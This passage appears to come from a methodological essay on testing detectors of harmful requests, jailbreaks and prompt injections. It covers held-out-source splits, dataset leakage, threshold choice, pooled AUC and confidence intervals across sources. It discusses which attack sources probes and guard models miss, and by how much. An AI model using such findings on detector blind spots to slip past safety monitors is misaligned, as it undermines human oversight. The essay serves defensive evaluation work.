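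Resemblance alone is not a good reason to merge datasets, either. AdvBench and HarmBench lie close together in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. When Fomin withheld them one at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of their requests, but it caught only 44.6% when both were withheld together. Withholding both removes nearly all plain harmful requests from the training data, so the second test measures whether the probe can detect a kind of content it was hardly trained on. That is reasonable to test, but it doesn't show whether the probe can handle a new collection of a familiar kind.

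### Near-duplicates

In an audit, Fomin found that 10.5% of examples were exact duplicates across datasets. All were benign, such as stock instructions and email headers that several benign datasets share. Leave-one-source-out testing doesn't eliminate this leak, although Fomin argues that it does. If the same instruction is in both Dolly and OpenOrca, withholding Dolly leaves the OpenOrca copy in the training data. Fomin is probably right that removing the duplicates would widen the gap between the random-split and leave-one-source-out scores, since the duplicates make some withheld benign prompts easier to classify and the random-split score is already near its ceiling.

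Exact matching also misses prompts that differ by a word or two. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested probes on 15 language models and sorted their data into *leak groups*. A leak group contains a prompt, its rewrites, any "minimal pair" (a harmful and a harmless prompt that differ only slightly), and near-duplicates with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. The Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B is

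J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, if two prompts each contain ten different words and share nine of them, the similarity of their word sets is 9/11, or 0.82, and they go into the same group. If they share eight, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67, and they don't. A fixed rule then assigns each whole group to either training or testing, and the program that builds the datasets checks that no group is in both.

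The similarity threshold can't replace the record of where a prompt came from. If someone adds 20 new tokens to a request of 12 distinct words, its similarity to the original is only 12/32, or 0.38. The threshold would miss this rewrite, but the rule that keeps rewrites with their originals would catch it.

Removing duplicates also doesn't turn a random split into a source-held-out test. Mishra and colleagues kept leak groups apart in their in-distribution test of 600 new items from the same sources as the training data. Their probes still reached an AUC of at least 0.998, and even a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.96 to 0.98. On 2,248 reworded prompts, the best linear probe that reads the end of the user's instruction fell to 0.81. That drop doesn't measure transfer alone, because the rewording deliberately makes harmful prompts look harmless and harmless ones look harmful.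 But copied prompts cannot explain the near-perfect in-distribution result, because it came after careful deduplication.

The reworded set isn't fully held out by source either. It includes 236 alarming-sounding rewrites of harmless Alpaca instructions, and Alpaca also supplies 427 of the 2,000 harmless examples in the largest training set. The leak groups keep each rewrite's original out of training, but other Alpaca instructions remain. Mishra and colleagues were stricter with a separate test set of 1,048 prompts, using only classifiers whose training data shared no source with it.

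### Five websites, one pipeline

In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller transfer gap than Fomin does. They trained a guard model, PolicyGuard-4B, to judge whether a web agent (a language model that operates websites) has broken a stated rule, such as a ban on deleting anything without confirmation. Their data covers five domains (Reddit, GitLab, a map site, an online shop and the shop's administration pages), and they withheld each in turn. Average accuracy was 90.8% on the withheld domain, compared with 93.3% on the domains used for training. They also call their test LODO, but the D stands for "domain".

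All five domains came from one pipeline. A single web agent, ScribeAgent, produced all 733 trajectories (records of actions) in WebArena, a simulated web environment. Wen and colleagues converted them into short steps with a fixed list of verbs. GPT-4o drafted the rules, gpt-oss-120B labelled the pairs of rules and trajectories by imitating human labels, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. Under the definition of a source used here, the whole benchmark is one source, and the experiment withholds one website at a time within it.

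Wen and colleagues argue that a model relying on "domain-specific templates or superficial synthesis patterns" would have done much worse on withheld domains. This is a good argument about templates that occur on only one website, but a pattern that the pipeline leaves in all five domains would help the model just as much on the withheld one.

At least two features of the pipeline could give a model a shortcut. One is that, to balance the data, Wen and colleagues paired trajectories with rules the agent had not broken, chosen at random from the same domain. A model could label many of these pairs correctly by noticing that the rule and the actions concern different things, without checking whether the agent followed the rule.

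The model may also have learnt the labeller's habits. When people relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with the benchmark's labels 89.8% of the time. A model that judged exactly as these people did would score about 90% on the benchmark, but PolicyGuard-4B scored 93.3% on its training domains. The agreement figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the higher score is only weak evidence of this.

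The 93.3% may also be the wrong baseline. In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues made sure that no trajectory appeared in both training and test data, and accuracy was 90.1%, slightly *below* the average for withheld domains. They describe no such separation for the in-domain scores in the domain experiment, so the same trajectory could have appeared on both sides, paired with different rules. Using the error rates from the main experiment as the baseline gives this comparison:

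| Website | Accuracy on new trajectories, website in training | Accuracy with website withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| Map | 94.0% | 90.2% |
| Reddit | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Shopping | 89.8% | 91.7% |

The first column may count the administration pages under Shopping, and the training sets differ in size. Still, performance drops clearly only on the map site. Withholding a website seems to reduce performance little more than withholding individual trajectories does, as one would expect if the five websites were variants of a single source.

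This evidence does not show that PolicyGuard-4B depends on artefacts. Llama-3.3-70B reached 90.5% without training on the benchmark, so a model can evidently do this well by reading the rule and the actions. But PolicyGuard-4B began as a small model that scored 69.0%, and it could have improved either by reading the rule and the actions or by relying on artefacts. A better test would use rules and trajectories that other people produced by other methods.

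### Choosing settings without the withheld source

Even with a good list of sources, information about the withheld ones can leak through the choice of settings, such as the threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe had an F1 of 0.793 over all withheld predictions. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raised F1 to 0.848 without any change to the probe, but finding that value required the labels of the withheld sources. The best threshold for a single source ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav, so a developer without those labels would have been unlikely to guess it.

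The choice of layer can leak in the same way. In the comparison of language models, Fomin picked layers by their withheld accuracy, except for Llama-3.1-8B, where Fomin kept the last layer as the standard choice even though layer 27 did slightly better. Fomin tested seven combinations of layer and position on Llama, and four of them show how selection can go wrong. The middle column below is calculated from the published accuracies, weighted by source size:

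| Layer and position | All 17 sources | The 16 without LLMail | LLMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31, end of user's message | 81.8% | 82.9% | 71.4% |
| 31, last token before the reply | 78.9% | 84.1% | 29.1% |
| 27, end of user's message | 82.3% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| 27, last token before the reply | 76.5% | 82.0% | 24.1% |

A developer who picks the layer and token position with the best average over all 17 sources will choose layer 27 at the end of the user's message and report that it catches 84.0% of LLMail's injections. But that choice depends on LLMail's own result. When LLMail is left out of the average, the best option is layer 31 at the last token before the reply, which catches only 29.1% of LLMail's injections.

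If the developer instead chooses the settings for each source using the other 16, the choice changes only for LLMail, but average accuracy over all 17 sources falls from 82.3% to 77.1%, below the untuned default. Fomin's main result for Llama avoids this problem, but the withheld scores for the other three language models may be somewhat too high.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three ways to choose settings:

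- *Training-domain validation* sets aside a random part of each training source and picks the settings that do best on it.
- *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* picks the settings with the best average over withheld training sources, then retrains on all of them.
- *Test-domain validation* picks the settings that do best on the test source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an "oracle" method, because a developer facing a truly new source could not use it.

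Fomin's choice of layers for the model comparison is a form of test-domain validation. Mishra and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation within the training data, which is close to training-domain validation. This doesn't leak the test labels, but it can be a poor guide because random splits are so easy. With 100 examples per class, their linear probes reached an AUC of about 1 at every strength of regularisation (the penalty on large weights), so they had to use a tie-breaking rule to choose the strength. For probes reading the last token before the reply, using a different tie-breaking rule raised the share of harmful prompts caught from 40.3% to 47.9% at the same number of false alarms.

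Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation resembles the final test more closely, but using it in a rotation requires one loop inside another. For a withheld source Dᵢ and a candidate setting λ, the researcher trains a classifier without both Dᵢ and one other source, Dⱼ, and scores it on Dⱼ. Repeating this for every other source gives the chosen setting:

λᵢ = the λ that maximises (1 / (K − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ M(f₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ^λ, Dⱼ)

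The researcher then trains on everything except Dᵢ with the setting λᵢ and scores Dᵢ once. The researcher can also use the same inner predictions to choose the threshold. The metric M must be defined for sources with only one class, so it can't be an AUC computed separately for each source.

This *nested* procedure is stricter than the LLMail calculation above because LLMail has no influence on the choice. The earlier calculation excluded LLMail's score, but LLMail was still in the training data of the probes that guided the choice.

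Each classifier trained without a given pair of sources serves two folds, so K sources and L settings require L × K(K − 1)/2 + K classifiers. With 17 sources and seven settings, the total is 969, which is feasible for simple classifiers such as probes because they train quickly. Training that many large guard models would take a great deal of compute, so fixing their settings in advance is more practical.

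### Target examples and pretraining

A source is also no longer held out if a few of its labelled examples are added to the training data. For example, the 50 extra prompts suggested for Latent Guard are a sensible way to cover a missing category of harm. But if they come from the test dataset, the classifier also learns that dataset's format and labelling rule, and the score then measures adaptation with 50 examples.

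A tester can separate these effects by instead adding 50 prompts on the same topic from another dataset to the training data. If these help as much as the test dataset's own prompts, the classifier probably needed the topic. If only those from the test dataset help, it probably learnt something about the dataset. The tester should remove any added prompts from the test set and also report the score without the extra training.

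Pretraining data is harder to control. The underlying language model may have been pretrained on AdvBench even when the probe's training data excludes it, because AdvBench was public a year before Llama-3.1 was released. Guard models carry a further risk because their developers train them on labelled harmful prompts. Mishra and colleagues warn that the training data for Llama Guard 3, which they use for comparison, may include some of their test benchmarks.

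Release dates can rule out some cases of contamination. The paper presenting LLMail appeared in 2025, after Llama-3.1, so Llama-3.1 is very unlikely to have been trained on that dataset. Qwen-3.5, released in 2026, could have been. The Llama probe did better on AdvBench than on LLMail, but this is not evidence of contamination, because plain requests and email injections differ in far more than their dates. A fairer test would compare AdvBench with newly written requests of the same kind. If contamination helps on withheld sources, the real transfer gap is larger than the measured one.

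### Rotating sources or one fixed outside set

Zizzo and colleagues used a fixed split, training four classifiers on 18 datasets and testing them on nine others, after removing duplicates within and between datasets. This let them run the same test on ready-made detectors, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Microsoft. Rotation isn't possible for commercial detectors because outsiders can't retrain them.

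The outside set has 10,327 benign examples but only 376 malicious ones. The malicious examples come from four datasets, which had 18, 79, 100 and 204 prompts before deduplication, so the largest, ToxicChat, supplies about half of them. The best classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, caught 91% of the malicious examples, with a margin of error of about 3 points from sampling prompts. That margin does not include uncertainty from the choice of datasets, and replacing ToxicChat with another collection could change the result by far more than 3 points.

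Some of the outside data may also be related to the training data. The training set includes jailbreaks collected from Reddit, Discord and other websites. Two of the outside datasets are public collections of jailbreaks. They contain many "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to play a character without restrictions. Deduplication removes copies, but popular jailbreaks circulate in many variants, which it may miss.

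A fixed split has another weakness, which is that the inside and outside tests contain different examples and one may simply be easier. The ready-made detectors provide a rough check, since Zizzo and colleagues did not train them on either set:

| Detector | Trained by Zizzo and colleagues | AUC, inside | AUC, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Yes | 0.996 | 0.976 |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 0.994 | 0.969 |
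| BERT | Yes | 0.994 | 0.945 |
| Random forest | Yes | 0.990 | 0.951 |
| LangKit injection detection | No | 0.863 | 0.954 |
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 0.864 | 0.905 |
| ProtectAI v2 | No | 0.569 | 0.772 |

The four trained classifiers lost 2 to 5 points on the outside set, while the three ready-made detectors gained 4 to 20. The outside set may therefore be easier, in which case the small losses understate how much performance drops on new sources. The gains could also have other explanations. LangKit compares prompts with an unpublished collection of known jailbreaks, which could include some of the outside prompts. The outside set also wasn't easier for every detector, since Llama Guard 2 caught 73% of the malicious prompts inside and 50% outside.

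Rotation avoids this problem because every example can receive both a random-split score and a withheld score. It also tests on far more data, including about 49,000 harmful examples in Fomin's case. But researchers look at the withheld scores repeatedly as they develop a method, and each change they make in response leaks a little information about those sources into the method.

With enough data, the two designs work well together. Developers can rotate through most of their sources while they work on the classifier, and leave a separately collected group of sources, with a few thousand harmful examples, untouched until they have fixed every setting.

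## Which scores can be compared across withheld sources?

Leave-one-source-out testing gives one set of predictions per withheld source, and the sources differ in size and in the proportion of their examples that are harmful. Some scores change when only that proportion changes. Others are undefined on a source with a single class, or depend on a threshold that suited the training data. No single score avoids all of these problems.

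### The class mix changes F1

Let π be the share of harmful examples in a source, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Then

F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f)

A classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.84 on a source where half the examples are harmful and 0.43 on a source where 5% are. The difference comes entirely from the share of harmful examples, not from how well the classifier transfers.

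Setting r and f to 1 gives the F1 of a program that flags everything, 2π/(1 + π). This baseline takes seconds to work out for each source, and it can change how a result looks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, collected *skills*, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts that extend a language-model agent. Their benchmark has 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 benign ones. They trained a linear classifier on the words in each skill's instructions and withheld, in turn, four sources that contain both classes. The last two columns below are calculated from their published figures:

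| Withheld source | Malicious / benign | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged | F1 if classes were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap | 86 / 45 | 67.4% | 93.3% | 0.624 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| SkillTrustBench | 2,783 / 1,643 | 85.0% | 76.2% | 0.739 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| ATR Skill Security | 21 / 455 | 95.2% | 63.3% | 0.122 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| SkillFortifyBench | 90 / 90 | 100% | 50.0% | 0.800 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

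On AgentTrap, the classifier flagged 42 of the 45 benign skills but only 58 of the 86 malicious ones, so it was more likely to flag a benign skill than a malicious one. Its F1 was still 0.624, which looks mediocre but usable. Flagging everything would have given a higher F1 on both AgentTrap and SkillTrustBench.

ATR Skill Security has by far the lowest F1, mostly because so few of its skills are malicious. The classifier caught 20 of the 21, with a lower false-positive rate than on the first two sources. If the classes were equal in size, this source would have the second-best F1 of the four.

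A program that flags everything is less likely to get a misleadingly high macro-F1, but the score still depends on the class mix. The published macro-F1 is 0.351 on AgentTrap and 0.329 on ATR Skill Security, which makes the two sources look about equally hard. If the classes in each source were the same size, the scores would be about 0.31 and 0.63.

Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, has the same weakness because a random ordering scores about π. Among the six mixed-class sources in Fomin's benchmark, BIPIA has the lowest AUC, at 0.655, but Qualifire has the lowest average precision, at 0.719. A random ordering would score about 0.95 on BIPIA, which is 95% harmful, and about 0.40 on Qualifire, which is 40% harmful.

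Wang, Liu and colleagues do not average the rows of their table because the label mixes differ so much that, in their view, F1 and accuracy measure different things in different rows. They also note that many of their other sources contain only one class and cannot appear in the table. They therefore treat the spread as evidence that difficulty varies by source, not as an estimate of performance on new sources. Their decision not to average seems right for F1 and accuracy. Averaging recall and the false-positive rate is easier to defend, since neither depends on the class mix. Those averages are 87% and 71%, respectively, but a mean of only four sources has a very wide uncertainty interval.

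Even these two rates can mislead when a tester pools counts from several sources. In their main test, Wang, Liu and colleagues withheld three sources together, and the classifier flagged 95.6% of the malicious skills and 62.4% of the benign ones. Of the 839 malicious skills, 728 came from SkillHarm, which has no benign skills. Of the 545 benign skills, 455 came from ATR Skill Security, which has only 21 malicious ones. The first percentage is therefore mostly recall on SkillHarm and the second is mostly the false-positive rate on ATR Skill Security, so together they don't describe how the classifier performs on one kind of data.

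The separate results support the same conclusion in this case, because recall was above 90% on all three sources and the false-positive rate was above 50% on both sources with benign skills. On the random split, recall was 96.5% and the false-positive rate was 9.4%, so a tester who looked only at recall would have found almost no transfer gap.

Whether to average per-source scores or pool the counts depends on the question. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which F1 is 66.7% on a fold of 10 cases and 80.0% on a fold of 90. The average is 73.3%, but F1 calculated from the combined counts is 79.6%. According to the guide, the combined figure describes performance on a random held-out case, while the average describes performance on a random group. The average is closer to what a developer wants to know about a new source, although a score from a fold of 10 cases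 is very noisy.

### Pooled AUC mixes sources and classifiers

AUC doesn't depend on the class mix, which makes it attractive for comparing sources. The difficulty comes when a tester pools the sources. Suppose there are two small ones:

| Source | Harmful scores | Benign scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1 |

Within each source, every harmful example scores higher than every benign one. Pooling the two sources gives 16 harmful-benign pairs. In four of them, a harmful example from B scores lower than a benign one from A, so the pooled AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 fails on both sources because it flags everything in A and nothing in B.

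In general, let source i have mᵢ harmful examples and source j have nⱼ benign ones, with totals M and N. Let Aᵢⱼ be the share of pairs in which a harmful example from i outscores a benign one from j, counting ties as half. Then

pooled AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ (mᵢnⱼ / MN) Aᵢⱼ

Only the terms with i = j compare examples from the same source. The published sizes and class shares in Fomin's benchmark imply that these terms cover about 2% of all pairs. The pooled AUC of 0.912 therefore almost entirely measures how attacks from one source rank against benign text from another. Perfect ranking within every source would raise it by less than 0.01.

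Comparisons between sources matter to an operator, who has to apply one threshold to emails, chats and tool outputs. But in leave-one-source-out testing, when a harmful example from source i is compared with a benign one from source j, their scores come from different classifiers, f₋ᵢ and f₋ⱼ. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than the other, the pooled AUC changes, even though nobody would deploy the two together. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) calls pooling "very risky" for this reason, especially when a small change in the training data changes the classifier a lot. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) adds that merging folds assumes calibrated models, in which a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm in every fold.

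The resulting error is often in one direction. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) found pooled AUCs below 0.5 on random data, where a fair test should average 0.5. This happens because withholding harmful examples leaves a more benign training set, which lowers the classifier's scores.

As an extreme example, suppose there are three sources of 100 examples each, one all harmful, one all benign and one split equally between the two. A useless classifier ignores the text and always outputs the share of harmful examples in its training data. When the harmful source is withheld, the classifier gives each of its examples a score of 0.25, because 50 of the other 200 examples are harmful. It gives 0.75 to the benign source and 0.5 to the mixed one. The pooled AUC is about 0.06, as if the classifier had learnt to rank benign examples above harmful ones. On the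 mixed source alone, the AUC is 0.5, which is correct for a classifier that ignores the text.

The effect is milder in real data. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of classifiers for eye-movement recordings, shuffled the labels so that little was left to learn. On the task of telling native from non-native readers, the average AUC within folds stayed close to 0.5. The pooled AUC averaged 0.48 to 0.49 when the folds had balanced classes, but 0.41 when they did not.

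When the sources in a safety benchmark are used as folds, their classes are about as unbalanced as they can be. Fomin's class reweighting should remove most of the resulting bias, but it doesn't put the separate probes' scores on one scale.

Comparisons between two methods are less affected, because much of the error is common to both. In the eye-movement study, pooled and within-fold estimates of a *change* in performance differed by a median of only 0.002 and never by more than 0.051. But a larger gap is possible. If a new method raised all the scores in source B by 0.5, the pooled AUC in the small example would rise from 0.75 to 1 without any change in the ranking within either source. That improvement would be useful to an operator in a single deployed classifier, but it would have no value if it came only from a better match between two folds.

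A cleaner way to compare two sources is to score both with the same classifier. In leave-pair-out cross-validation, which the 2018 paper builds on, the researcher withholds one positive and one negative example together and compares their scores from the same model. This should also work for whole sources, if the researcher trains a classifier without i and j and uses it to calculate Aᵢⱼ. With 17 sources this requires 136 classifiers, which a developer who used nested selection to choose settings will already have trained.

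Otherwise, the simplest choice is to report an AUC for each source and average them. This never mixes scores from different classifiers, but the AUCs are noisy for small sources, and the average leaves out the 11 single-class sources in Fomin's benchmark.

### A shared benign pool

A source with only harmful examples can still have an AUC if the benign examples come from somewhere else. In a study of adding a short instruction after the user's prompt, David and Fomin ranked the harmful examples of each withheld dataset against one fixed pool of benign ones. Nine of their 13 datasets contain harmful examples, but only four of the nine also contain benign ones. The shared pool makes it possible to compute an AUC for all nine, and a difference between two sources can't come from one having harder benign examples.

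Even with the pool, scores for different withheld sources come from different classifiers. David and Fomin scored every example with a probe that had not trained on its dataset, and they warn that offsets between folds make differences between methods more reliable than the AUCs themselves. A tester can avoid the offsets by keeping the whole pool out of every training set, so that f₋ᵢ scores both the harmful examples from Dᵢ and the pool. However, this leaves the classifier fewer benign sources to learn from.

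More seriously, the result depends on what is in the pool. The four all-benign datasets that contribute to David and Fomin's pool, 10k Prompts, Dolly, OpenOrca and SoftAge, contain ordinary instructions and chat prompts. A classifier that only recognises role-play could rank nearly every role-play jailbreak above these prompts. It would do much worse against a pool that included harmless role-play, such as people writing fiction with a chatbot.

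Results on Jayavibhav, which is half harmful and half benign, suggest that this matters in practice. When Fomin withheld Jayavibhav, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B labelled only 69.1% of the dataset's examples correctly. Moving to the best threshold for Jayavibhav improved F1 by less than 1 point, so a badly placed threshold was not the main problem. But when David and Fomin ranked Jayavibhav's attacks against the shared pool, a similar probe on the same language model reached an AUC of 0.954.

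The likely explanation is that Jayavibhav's attacks are easy to tell from ordinary chat but hard to tell from Jayavibhav's own benign prompts. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different samples, and one reports accuracy while the other reports AUC. But a shared-pool AUC of 0.954 clearly shouldn't be read as the chance of ranking an attack above a benign prompt that resembles it.

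If a source has its own benign examples, a tester can report both AUCs. A large difference between them suggests that the pool is too easy. For an all-harmful source, the best substitute is a second benign pool in a similar format, such as real emails for injected emails or harmless tool outputs for injected tool outputs.

A high AUC also leaves open how many attacks a classifier catches when it may raise very few false alarms. David and Fomin therefore report recall at a false-positive rate of 1% as well. These are some of their results without the added instruction:

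| Language model | Withheld source | AUC, shared pool | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 0.983 | 77.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | AdvBench | 0.980 | 21.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak | 0.917 | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 0.809 | 24.2% |

On AdvBench the two models have almost the same AUC, but one probe catches nearly four times as many harmful requests. WildJailbreak has a much higher AUC than HarmBench but a lower recall. AUC averages over the whole benign pool, while recall at a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few benign examples with the highest scores. In a pool of 5,000, the top 50 set the threshold. David and Fomin therefore treat this recall as noisy and trust its direction more than its size.

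### Thresholds transfer worse than rankings

The best threshold in Fomin's test varied by source, from 0.01 to 0.73. Using 0.5 for every source therefore lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and by 8 on Deepset, where the best threshold was 0.01, but by less than 1 on SafeGuard.

Some of this range comes from F1 itself. On BIPIA, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.98, so the best threshold would be very low even if the scores had transferred well. This doesn't explain Deepset's low threshold, because only 37% of Deepset is harmful and flagging everything there gives an F1 of 0.54. The low threshold there means that many of Deepset's attacks got very low scores.

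A threshold can be just as wrong in the other direction, flagging too many benign skills. On the random split, the skill classifier flagged 11 of 97 benign skills from ATR Skill Security. When Wang, Liu and colleagues withheld that source along with two others, it flagged 293 of 455. The AUC over the whole test also fell from 0.986 to 0.809, which means the classifier got worse at ranking harmful skills above benign ones, so a new threshold could have fixed only part of the problem.

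Hamid, Jha and Rahimi (2026), in *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications*, make the strongest claim that rankings transfer and thresholds don't. They measured how often each email used words from categories such as urgency, trust and greed, and trained a logistic regression on those frequencies. They then withheld each of six email collections in turn:

| Withheld source | Emails | AUC | Accuracy at default threshold |
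|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS_08 | 32,670 | 0.62 | 56% |
| Enron | 28,307 | 0.70 | 63% |
| Ling | 2,854 | 0.84 | 77% |
| SpamAssassin | 5,649 | 0.68 | 65% |
| Nazario | 1,523 | – | 29% |
| Nigerian Fraud | 3,229 | – | 77% |

The four AUCs average 0.71, close to the 0.73 from a random split, but accuracy on Nazario is only 29%. Hamid and colleagues conclude that the features "transfer as a ranking but the decision threshold does not".

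Nazario contains only malicious emails, so its 29% is a recall, and it has no AUC. The classifier may rank these emails above most benign ones but still score most of them below the threshold, or it may rank them no higher than benign emails. The published results don't show which is true, but ranking the Nazario emails against a shared pool of benign emails would.

On the four mixed sources, accuracy is low mainly because the ranking is weak. If the two classes were the same size and their scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.70 would correspond to an accuracy of about 64% at the best threshold. The model reached 63% on Enron. The same calculation gives 59% for CEAS_08, where the model reached 56%. The 0.73 is not quite the right baseline either, because an AUC on a random split includes comparisons between examples from different sources, while the four averaged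 AUCs do not.

### Recall at a matched false-positive rate

A fair comparison of two detectors fixes the false-positive rate and compares their recall. For a target rate α, the tester sets the threshold so that a share α of a chosen set of benign examples scores above it. Fomin did this to compare the Llama-3.1-8B probe with PromptGuard 2, a ready-made detector that flagged 0.4% of the benign examples:

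| Attack type | PromptGuard 2, 0.4% false positives | Probe at threshold 0.5, 6.8% | Probe matched at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 69.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| Password extraction | 100% | 79.2% | 11.5% |

At its default threshold, the probe seems better than PromptGuard 2 on three of the four types, but at the same false-positive rate it keeps its lead only on plain harmful requests. When matched to LlamaGuard's false-positive rate of 3.0%, the probe did better than LlamaGuard on jailbreaks, indirect injections and password extraction, and worse on plain requests. So the ranking of detectors depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

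The false-alarm rates match only on the benign examples used to set the threshold. Fomin pooled the five all-benign sources, whose rates differ widely. At the 0.5 threshold, the average is 6.8%, but the rates range from 0.4% on Dolly to 17.4% on Enron. Enron supplies less than a quarter of these benign examples but nearly two-thirds of the false alarms. A company that screens email should expect a rate closer to Enron's.

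Fomin's procedure is fair for comparing detectors, since each is allowed the same false-alarm rate on the same examples. It doesn't use the labels of the withheld attacks. But it sets the threshold on benign sources that are part of the test, so the 0.4% false-alarm rate is exact by construction and does not predict the rate on a new benign source.

To predict that rate, the developer has to fix the threshold before seeing any example from the withheld source, benign or harmful. A random share of the training sources is a poor basis for setting it, as the skill classifier's false alarms on ATR Skill Security show. It is better to keep one or more benign sources out of training, score them with f₋ᵢ, set the threshold on those scores, and apply it unchanged to Dᵢ. The developer should report both the recall and the false-positive rate on Dᵢ, because the difference between that false-positive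 rate and the target is the threshold's own transfer gap.

An operator with ordinary traffic can set the threshold on a sample of it. This is legitimate for claims about new attacks on a familiar service, because the operator would have the same sample in real use, but not for claims about services the developer has never seen. Setting the threshold on the benign half of the withheld source gives a best case, which can still be useful for comparing rankings if the tester labels it as a best case.

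Setting a threshold at a low false-positive rate also requires many benign examples. AgentTrap has 45 benign skills, so a false-positive rate measured on it can only move in steps of 2.2 percentage points and cannot be set to 1%. David and Fomin took 343 benign prompts from Deepset. A 1% rate on those prompts is about three false positives, so one unusual prompt could shift the threshold and the recall.

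## How much can a handful of sources tell us?

Adding benign prompts makes a threshold more stable, but more prompts from the same sources provide very little information about a new source. The sample size for a claim about new sources is the number of sources, not the number of examples.

The six entirely harmful sources in Fomin's benchmark show how much this matters. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe's recall on them when withheld was 90.8%, 42.8%, 98.9%, 71.4%, 79.4% and 55.8%. Together they contain 23,120 examples, and the probe caught 75.4% of these. If every example were an independent draw, the standard error would be

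√(0.754 × 0.246 / 23,120) = 0.0028

which gives a 95% interval of 75.4% plus or minus 0.6 points. That is a fair interval for new prompts from the same six sources in the same proportions. It is useless for a new source, and none of the six recalls falls inside it.

The alternative is to treat each source as one observation. The six recalls have a mean r̄ of 73.2% and a standard deviation s of 21.2 points. With K sources, the 95% interval for the mean is

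r̄ ± t × s / √K = 73.2 ± 2.57 × 21.2 / √6

or about 51% to 95%. The multiplier t is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96 because six values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. This interval is for the average recall over all the sources that might have been collected. An operator about to face one new source needs a *prediction interval*, which also allows for the spread of individual sources around the average:

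r̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/K) = 73.2 ± 58.8

The result runs from about 14% to beyond 100%, so in practice to the ceiling.

If the standard deviation stayed at 21 points, about 70 sources would be enough to estimate the mean to within 5 points. But the prediction interval would never get narrower than about 41 points either way, however many sources were added, because the sources themselves vary that much.

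The same calculation on the five entirely benign sources gives a mean false-positive rate of 6.5%, with an interval from zero to about 15%. The prediction interval for the next benign source reaches 27%.

### How many examples is a source worth?

Survey statisticians have long dealt with samples that come in groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses Kish's *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average:

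DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same group. In Fomin's six sources, ρ is roughly 0.23 and n̄ is 3,853, so the design effect is about 880. Dividing the 23,120 prompts by 880 gives about 26, so the whole collection estimates average recall over sources about as precisely as 26 prompts that each come from a different source.

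Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors* for language-model tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. These errors are calculated from the total error of each group, so examples that succeed or fail together no longer count as independent. On the reading test DROP, clustering tripled the standard error. Miller also suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which would be useful for tests on withheld sources.

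The method needs many clusters. Applied to Fomin's six sources, it gives a standard error of 2.9 points, which is ten times the naive figure but still far too small. LLMail and Mosscap supply 87% of the examples, and their recalls happen to be only 8 points apart, so the estimated variation between sources is small. If recall really varies between sources with a standard deviation of 21 points, an average dominated by two sources has a standard error of about 13 points. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, and few harmful-content benchmarks have that many sources. With 11 to 20 clusters, it reports, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

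A tester can also inflate the number of sources by splitting them. Mosscap's password attacks come from eight levels of difficulty, and LLMail's injections come from three. Counting each level as a source would turn six sources into 15 and narrow the interval without adding new collectors or labelling rules.

### What the intervals assume

Both source-level intervals assume that recall is normally distributed across sources. This can't be exactly true, since the prediction interval extends past 100%. One remedy is to convert each recall r to its log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), compute the interval on that scale and convert back. The prediction interval then runs from about 4% to 99.8%. With six sources, the lower limit depends heavily on the choice of scale, so neither 14% nor 4% is very reliable as an exact figure. The standard deviation of 21 points is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from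 about 13 to 52 points.

A tester can drop the assumption of normality and assume only that the sources are *exchangeable*, meaning that the next source is as likely as any of the first six to be the hardest or the easiest. The chance that it is harder than all six is 1 in 7, and the chance that its score falls between the current worst and best is 5 in 7, or 71%. A tester would need 39 sources for the range of observed scores to be a 95% prediction interval.

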